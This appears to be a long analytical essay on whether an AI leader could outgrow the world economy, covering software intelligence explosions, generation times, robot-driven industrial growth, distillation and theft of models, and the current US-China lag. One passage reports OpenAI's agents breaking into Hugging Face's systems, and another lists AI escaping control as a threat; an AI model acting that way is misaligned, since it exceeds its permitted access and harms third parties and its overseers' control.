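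The estimates of r are very uncertain. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, whereas growth models usually assume it would less than double because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and there would be no explosion.

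Chan and colleagues mention that estimates of r could be too high because the data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a smarter AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

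Diminishing returns could slow progress, and so could a limited supply of compute and data. The limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it does. By 2028, the supply of internet data will be growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress, although models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers.

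Tasks that are hard to automate could also hold progress back unless automation is fast enough. There is little evidence about which tasks would remain. The fourth friction is time, since a training run can take three months or more and extra researchers cannot simply skip it.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord shows why this last friction matters so much. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI cannot help build its successor until it exists. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, while in AI the steps can last months.

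Each generation adds a finite amount, so growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough to fit in infinitely many generations. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described in 1985 how this could happen if the AIs doing the research ran on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

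If generation times shrank more slowly, from 1 year to 1/2, 1/3 and then 1/4 of a year, their total would still grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades, while developing a better way to train a model might take months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

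If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, a lead is better measured in generations than in months. If that time is three months, a rival six months behind is two generations behind. Its AI is a quarter as capable as the leader's if capability doubles with each generation, and a hundredth as capable if it grows tenfold. If each generation squared the capability of the last, capability could go from 10 to 100 to 10,000, and the rival would be at 10 when the leader reached 10,000. Growth would then be faster than exponential, without capability becoming infinite in a finite time, and a six-month lead would be worth more with each generation.

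The last doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation takes about 16 days. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, either each new model would have to bring nearly six doublings at once, or most of the improvement would have to come from refining existing models between runs. Chan and colleagues suggest such refinement as a way around the delay, but say nobody knows how far it can go.

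Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, Ord's r would be 1.3 and theirs would be 2. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for progress speeding up. With the estimates above, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

Measurements of progress may not show in advance how large a lead will become. If an AI's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing superexponentially, but it could still be on a path with no asymptote or about to settle at a steady rate. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

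### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

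OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models.

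These figures measure activity more than progress. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with them, because tasks that AI does badly would become bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more compute than in 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

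In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI's help was making up for ideas getting harder to find.

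So far, the companies have good evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but not that progress has started to speed itself up. Chan and colleagues also think the gains are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they expect newer systems to be getting close. Training efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, so a six-month lead makes training about 2.5 times as efficient.

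The leader could also choose to give up some of its lead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If the leader paused completely for two weeks, its lead would shrink by two weeks at any speed of progress. But if progress were ten times as fast, the rival would gain 20 weeks' worth of today's progress in that time.

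## How fast intelligence could become factories and output

Having software 10,000 times as efficient as its rival's would not give a company more power stations or steel mills. The company might design a better robot in days, but making a million of them would still take metal, motors, electricity and factory space. At first it would also take people, because very few robots can yet build other robots. The company could outgrow others only by turning its software into physical production before they caught up. In Sytsma's model for RAND, too, the leader has to pay for new hardware with what its AI has already earned.

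### From human hands to machines that copy themselves

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by talking a novice through assembling a machine. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that, with today's physical technology, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things to precise designs.

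The yearly figure has the best evidence, because governments record what factories use. Davidson thinks the best possible technology would allow doublings in weeks, which is a guess about machines that nobody has built. Some bacteria divide in half an hour, so self-copying machinery can be fast, but bacteria don't make steel or computer chips.

The country that leads in software might not lead in the later stages. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still become dominant in industry. The first stage also depends on existing workers and factories, most of which are outside the US.

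### A company against the world's capital

Davidson's essay for Forethought considers the hardest case, a single company. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, and therefore on nearly all the world's cognitive labour, the company would still need more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else combined. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson estimates that the capital producing it is worth four times as much, or $400 trillion. The company could not buy a majority of this capital, because even if it spent $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, buying half would take 200 years.

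The company would have to grow its own capital instead. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world has.

Davidson thought capital was unlikely to double every month so soon after AGI. He expected it to double about once a year. At that rate, the company's $1 trillion would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, and would grow to about $1.7 trillion in the nine months the company had.

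Davidson now thinks the company would need monthly doublings only from just after a software intelligence explosion, rather than from the arrival of AGI. He had originally assumed that factories improve mainly through production experience. On that assumption, once the rest of the world had AGI and still had more capital, it would gain more experience in its next doubling than the company had ever had, and its technology would pull ahead. But the company's AI would keep improving after AGI, and a much smarter AI might learn far more from each robot it built. By the end of the intelligence explosion, the company would also have had longer to experiment with robots.

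This makes the company's success more plausible, but Davidson still thinks it will probably fail. In the discussion below the Forethought essay, he called the nine-month lead and the $1 trillion too generous. He thought the most likely route to success was a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital that doubled in a month at first and then faster. The doublings have to speed up, because at a steady one a month, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months, or 4 per cent of the $400 trillion the rest of the world has. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company would pass the rest of the world before the six months were up.

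### Where the yearly doubling comes from

The most detailed case for yearly doublings is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

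Binder takes the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces all the workers with robots and computer chips. He then calculates how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He finds that it could double roughly once a year, even with no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves.

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but robots would make it worth investing far more in new factories. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

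Binder's technical paper *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* calculates the doubling time under different assumptions. If factories kept their present hours, output would double in about 15 months. If they ran as hard as they could in an emergency, it would double in under 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 15 months to just over two years, a larger effect than his article suggests. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

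Raw materials matter relatively little, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output and the economy could afford much more expensive ores. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times the size would use up most of the reserves. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would double about every two years at today's costs.

In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder estimates that redesigning production for cheap robot labour would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Companies would no longer need offices or canteens, and they would build less durable machines, since an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine made to last 30 years. Some old methods would become economical again. For example, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and little machinery would be preferable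 to a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery.

Construction delays make much faster growth difficult. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate a if new factories were ready at once, but each investment takes a time L to become productive. Its actual growth rate g is then given by

g = a·e^(−gL)

When a factory takes six months to build, its materials sit idle for about three months on average, because builders add them gradually. A three-month delay would lengthen a doubling time of one year to only about 14 months, but it would lengthen a doubling time of one month to 2.4 months. Davidson's company would then turn its $1 trillion into only about $14 trillion in nine months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the current record, so monthly doublings would need either much faster construction or machines far more productive for their cost.

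### Starting from today's economy

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machine tools, metals, construction and power. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little of the equipment that makes more equipment. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* estimates how long it would take to shift from today's economy to that one if AI could do every job from the first day and people's consumption never fell.

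Machinery and metal production could double within months, because the US makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity, the slowest of the essential industries to grow, could not double in the first two years even if the economy reinvested everything it could. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, the first doubling would take four to five years. The second would take a little over two more if the economy reinvested half its output. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else uses it.

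These figures make Davidson and Hadshar's first stage look optimistic. In that stage, they expect physical output to rise tenfold within a few years while people still do the manual work. Binder expects electricity supply to take longer than that just to double, even with robots doing all the work. Both estimates can be right only if AI finds much better ways to use existing machines and power, a possibility Binder deliberately leaves out.

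Robot production would have to grow from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months, but output of arms only every eight years. Judging by the Second World War and the recent boom in military drones, Epoch thinks a surge in demand could cut the doubling time for established types of robot to 10–16 months, with human engineers and factory workers in charge. In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are at work by about the fourth year.

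Power is already short. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Slow grid connections are limiting their growth, as are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (joining finished chips into a working unit). In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, developers have planned far more data centres than the grid can support. On the agency's projection, this well-funded industry would need nearly five years to double its electricity use, about as long as the four to five years Binder allows for the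 entire American supply to double.

That projection assumes human builders and existing policies, and robots working day and night could lay cables faster. But Binder's fastest estimates also assume that permits take no time. A government in a race might waive permits, though it would have to override many landowners and local authorities.

The shortage of chip packaging is relevant to a dispute in the comments on Binder's first paper. One reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because nobody can quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder was sceptical because chips would be a small part of the economy's capital, but he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail. The reader has the better argument for the early years, because every robot needs chips and even a small industry can be slow to expand.

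### Tasks that hold up the rest

Economists who expect slow growth do so mainly because they doubt that machines will soon do everything. Jones points out that the computer on your desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). The other parts of your work have not sped up nearly as much.

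Jones and Tonetti express this through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it well below 1. If σ is one half, for example, their formula for total output Y becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. Suppose all the tasks start out equal. If machines then did half of them infinitely well, total output would only double. It would double again if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. If machines did 19 tasks out of 20 infinitely well, output would rise 20-fold even before anybody moved. Most of the gains therefore come from automating the last few tasks.

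Their history of the US economy supports this. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Better machines for tasks that were already automated contributed little by comparison. However, the estimate depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated each year, a step the economists call "heroic".

Even in their extreme case, in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth reaches only 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier. Output doubles every five years and eight months at 13 per cent growth, and every two years and eight months at 30 per cent.

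A few tasks that machines never take over would hold back growth much more than a delay in automating them. In an early draft, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy with a small set of such tasks, and its growth eventually fell back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) studies physical work of this kind. If computing power is limited, people could keep some jobs because automating them would take too much of it, but if it can grow without limit, people keep them only if some essential physical task would take an infinite amount to automate.

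That last condition is hard to believe. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so machines can already do delicate work under skilled control. Automating a task might remain too expensive for ten years, but a permanent barrier would require a reason no machine could ever do what a human body does.

Binder also replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. This answers the claim that bottlenecks would prevent rapid growth, but a 20-fold rise is not enough to outgrow the world. If American output rose 20-fold while everyone else's stood still, the US share would go from a quarter to 87 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the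 US would have to automate the remaining tasks as well.

*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the US president's annual economic report, accepts that AI able to do every human task would lead to "absolutely explosive growth", but analyses only specialised AI.

Research to improve factories could also be slow. Chan and colleagues, who take a software explosion seriously, think that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, suppliers of specialised materials, and regulators. This is a stronger objection to monthly doublings than to yearly ones, because Binder's yearly figure assumes no research.

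### From AGI to national power

A state could have AGI and still fail to gain much from it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either the US or China. The state would have to find valuable tasks that its AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS warns that this could sometimes be unworkable.

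Cost could be a serious problem for the first such systems. In Binder's central estimate, an AI server that costs $425,000, including its building and power supply, could replace more than a hundred workers. But estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by up to a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing power as Binder assumes, the same server would replace only about one. The price of any given level of AI has been falling quickly, so the high cost might delay the leader by only a year or two, but a rival could catch up in that time.

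CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Only the first is the growth argument. Influence over information could come sooner because it needs few new factories, while most new weapons would have to be built in the same factories as robots. The last two could leave the leader weaker. An AI that escaped control would probably do its first damage in the country that built it, and a government facing mass unemployment might be unable to devote half of national output to building machines. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the social effects for this reason.

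### The lead each doubling time requires

The table shows how long a lead the US would need under each of these assumptions if it started with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world either stood still during the lead or followed the same path later.

| Assumption | Output doubles every | Lead needed for half of world output | Lead needed for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti's extreme case in 2040 | 5 years 8 months | 9 years | 47 years |
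| Full automation without fossil fuels | 2 years | 3 years 2 months | 16 years |
| Full automation with today's methods | 1 year | 1 year 7 months | 8 years 3 months |
| Full automation with redesigned production | 6 months | 10 months | 4 years 1 month |
| Davidson's company example | 1 month | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| Davidson's guess at the best possible technology | 1 week | 11 days | 8 weeks |

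Davidson's company would need about 5 per cent longer than the times in the last column, because it has to grow 400-fold. A lead of less than a year is enough to reach 99 per cent only in the last two rows, and both require machines far beyond any that exist. The US might also need longer than the table shows if its share of world output is measured in dollars, because Binder counts physical goods, whose prices would fall steeply once machines made them all.

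The table also leaves out the slow start. On Binder's figures, the US would need five or six years after full automation arrives to triple its electricity supply. He writes that a two-year head start "means four times the production", but this is true only once both economies are doubling every year. If a rival automated its economy two years after the US, American electricity supply would not yet have doubled.

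## Whether rivals could copy what the leader invents

If output doubled once a year, the US would have to stay ahead for more than eight years to produce 99 per cent of the world's output. During those years, its rivals could copy much of what it knew instead of rediscovering it. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson finds this technological diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument, and it is the issue he is least sure about.

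Countries behind the frontier have often grown faster than the leaders because they can adopt methods that others have already tested, instead of having to find out what works. Economists call this catch-up growth. Japan, South Korea and China all had decades of it, growing much faster than the US.

But China's catch-up was slow. After more than 40 years of rapid growth, its output per person in 2022 was still only about a third of the American level. For most of that time, American companies willingly sold China technology and American universities willingly trained its students. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would try to stop both.

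### Published results

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret but published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model. Davidson says DeepSeek developed it by copying and improving on American training techniques.

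According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own. It would also have to work out which details mattered. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need from other companies' releases. Epoch doubts that learning from rivals can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power.

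Three months is a small delay at today's pace. If progress sped up tenfold and training still took three months, the leader would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress while a rival trained its copy.

### Training on the leader's answers

A rival can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and a rival can do it with any model it can ask enough questions.

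*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on worked solutions from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The small model's score on primary-school maths problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on final answers alone raised it to only 3 per cent. On harder problems, the model scored between 12 and 16 per cent after training on worked solutions, and 11 per cent after training on final answers alone. Worked solutions therefore helped a lot, but mostly with easy problems, though a larger model could probably learn more from them.

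American companies and agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this. In February, Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

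In a joint advisory that month (2026), three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) also accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "critical core" of their work. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

Nobody has estimated in months how much time distillation saves. Anthropic says it takes "a fraction of the time" of independent development, and the agencies say only that it significantly shortens development. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

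Test scores give a rough idea of how much distillation helps. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by a Washington think tank, tracks the American lead on an index of AI capability that combines more than 50 tests. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies trace the distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024, so most of the narrowing seems to have happened before the campaigns, and the lead grew during their first year. Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without distillation, but distillation alone evidently did not let them keep pace. SCSP also cautions that test scores cannot show how much of China's progress came from copying and how much from its own engineering.

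The leader can make distillation harder. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early estimate that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. But a 90 per cent cut would still have left Alibaba with the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported in February for three companies combined. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct questioning.

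Keeping the best models off the market is a surer defence, but in one field, hacking, it did not prevent a rival from catching up within half a year. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model, which anyone can download, was about as good at building complete cyberattacks.

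### Theft, spies and departing staff

Stealing the leader's model would save a rival the most time. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A rival that copied them would have the model the same day, but would still need enough chips to run it. The leader would also keep improving its own version, so one theft would close the gap in models only briefly.

AI companies may be poorly protected against theft. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo recalled security experts at major AI companies telling him that Chinese intelligence had probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it wanted. This is hearsay. Chinese companies questioned Claude 151 million times, which they would have had little need to do if they already had the best American weights. So either the Chinese state has not taken the weights,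 or it has not shared them with those companies.

Spies and employees can take ideas as well as model weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets. The atomic bomb better illustrates how much time spying can save. Historians commonly estimate that spies saved the Soviet project a year or two. The American lead was 49 months, so without the spies it might have been five or six years.

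Employees who change jobs can also legally take what they know with them, including which experiments failed. California, where many of the leading American AI companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. This spreads knowledge mostly among American companies, so it is a bigger problem for a company trying to outgrow the world than for the US trying to do the same.

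### Taking products apart

Davidson thinks the leader can't realistically stop other countries from getting a few of its chips, phones or robots and taking them apart. The Soviet Union did this with the American B-29 bomber, which its engineers began dismantling in 1945. They flew a copy in May 1947. Copying saved the Soviet Union years of design work, but seven months after that flight, the Americans flew the B-47, a much faster jet bomber.

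A rival could also have the product without being able to make it. Davidson argues that even a company with superintelligence would need many months to reproduce ASML's chip-printing machines without ASML's help, because ASML keeps much of its knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads. His point was about how much the leader would depend on its suppliers. But if copying a human-designed machine would take superintelligence that long, people would probably find it even harder to copy one that superintelligence designed.

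### The factory in Germany

The leader might help other countries build its products, so they might not need to copy them. AGI would give American companies abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the US. Cognitive labour and these physical inputs are worth much more together than apart, so Davidson expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their services abroad.

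In his example, American AI teaches German workers how to make new robots with the machines they already have. These robots are made in Germany and build the next generation there. The same would happen in other countries, so most of the new robots would be outside the US even though American AI had designed them.

Whether Germany got rich from this would depend on competition between AI companies. A single American company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. In either case the factories' output would count as German, and the German government could tax it.

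Kokotajlo compared this to colonialism in the discussion below the essay. European colonisers built factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India, often through peaceful trade, but the local people did not end up in control. Davidson agreed that the analogy was chilling. He also thinks American companies might use their profits to buy most of the world's physical capital. The US could then own far more of the world's output than it produced at home.

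The comparison to a colony works best if American companies keep control of the technology, for example by instructing their AI to refuse any request to help copy American products. A German company that owned its robots and could repair and reproduce them without American AI would be in a much stronger position than a colony.

### Whether copying could keep up

Drawing on his 2019 post, Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Even if the leader's progress sped up 100-fold, foreign engineers would still take about as long as they do now to work out how a new product works and build their own.

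The table shows how far ahead the leader would get if human engineers needed two years to copy a product and the leader progressed at 100 times today's pace.

| Copier's speed compared with human engineers | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years | 200 years |
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| 50 times | 2 weeks | 4 years |
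| 100 times | 1 week | 2 years |

Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying an invention starts with more clues. He was imagining rival countries with AI about as good as the leader's, as in the last row, while Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers competing against superintelligence, as in the first.

A rival whose AI was six months behind would fall somewhere in between. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. He accepted that if Germany used Chinese AI to copy American products, it might then be too slow to catch up. Kokotajlo added that anything Germany copied would probably be obsolete by the time the copy was finished.

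Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks. Once AI does all the research, no people need to know the important secrets, and a foreign government can't plant a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. He thinks the owner could prevent leaks by its AIs much more easily than leaks by an industry full of people, and that better AI would make the owner harder to hack. This depends on the owner controlling its AI. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought technology spreads much less through them than through product sales and published results.

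Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be. His example was Israel with a six-month lead and 5 per cent of the world's compute, but he conceded that the US would probably catch up quickly because it had more than ten times as much compute. A small country would therefore need an unusually large amount of compute as well as a lead.

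They also disagreed about what would happen once the software explosion ended. Davidson expected Germany to have AI about as good as the leader's soon afterwards. If the industrial explosion still had years to go, Germany could use that time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the two explosions to overlap. He thought that by the time Germany had comparable AI, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful physical capital and could cut everyone else off.

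Davidson accepted that a leader with that much capital within six months of the software explosion could outgrow the world, but he was unsure that capital could double in under three months so early. Kokotajlo's fastest route was for superintelligence to develop nanotechnology in less than three months. He put the probability of this at more than 5 per cent but less than half.

Binder estimates that the first doubling of electricity supply would take four to five years, which supports Davidson's view. At that pace, a Germany that got equally good AI six months late would have missed very little physical growth. Kokotajlo's scenario needs new physical technology to spread through industry in months, and the leader would have to keep this technology secret while building huge numbers of machines with it.

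### What it would take to prevent copying

To keep rivals from copying its inventions, the leader would have to stop publishing, guard its laboratories, and refuse to sell its best AI and robots abroad. Davidson points out that banning such sales would reduce American output but increase the American share of future world output. A government would therefore ban them only if it cared more about its share of world output than about how much it produced.

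American companies cannot yet prevent even the copying that harms them. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. The US agencies recommended that companies share information about distillers and secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that rival companies have no established way to share such information, and that a large legitimate customer can look much like a distiller. In April the White House promised to help companies coordinate, but Lawfare found the measures underwhelming.

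A single company with a monopoly on superintelligence would have the least trouble coordinating. If it used the AI to invent its own products, it would have good reason to stop foreign customers from copying them. But if it only sold the AI to American manufacturers, who invented the products themselves, it could earn just as much by selling it to a German manufacturer that wanted to copy those products. The government would then have to protect the American manufacturers.

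A country has more factories than a company, but also more firms that want to sell abroad. If the US banned AI exports, its AI companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson also thinks that many Americans would object to making everybody poorer, themselves included, in order to dominate other democracies. Their objections might not matter after a coup, because a small group that had replaced officials and managers with obedient AI could forbid any sale it liked. A coup is one of the two ways he can see the US making the necessary effort.

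The other is a bloc of the US and its allies, which have already begun to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Germany would belong to the bloc, so robots built there would not be a worry, and so would suppliers such as ASML. But every additional member would have its own companies looking for customers and its own employees who knew the secrets. The leader therefore faces a trade-off, since a small group can keep a secret more easily but a large one has more of the factories needed to use it. Sharing everything would also prevent the US from outgrowing its allies.

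### Inventing a technology and using it widely

Keeping an invention secret helps the leader only if countries gain power by inventing things first, which Ding and Dafoe doubt. In *Engines of power*, they examine the military effects of electricity, a general-purpose technology that many industries could use. They argue that such technologies change military power broadly but slowly, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

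Ding makes the economic case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the US became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through much more of its industry. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and the US stayed ahead. In both cases, the country that gained most had plenty of ordinary engineers who could put the technology to work.

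If AI followed this pattern, a country could be a year behind the leader in AI models and still grow faster by using them in more of its factories. A leader that guarded its AI too closely could hold back its own growth, because its manufacturers would have trouble using a technology that only a few people could see.

AI might not follow this pattern. Adoption was slow in large part because trained people were scarce, and AGI could do the engineers' work, so the country with the best AI might also adopt it fastest. But that country would still have to install new machines and rebuild old factories, and a rival with more factories could start using AI in more places at once.

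## How far ahead the leaders are now

American companies have built every record-setting AI model since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have taken seven months on average to reach the same level, and most estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months. The leading American companies are much closer to one another. China is further behind in chips than in models, but it leads in electricity, robots and manufacturing.

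### How test scores become months

Epoch combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model seven points below it is about six months behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a method from exam marking. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and works out from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each model is and how hard each task is. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

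1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI rates AI models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its April 2026 evaluation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

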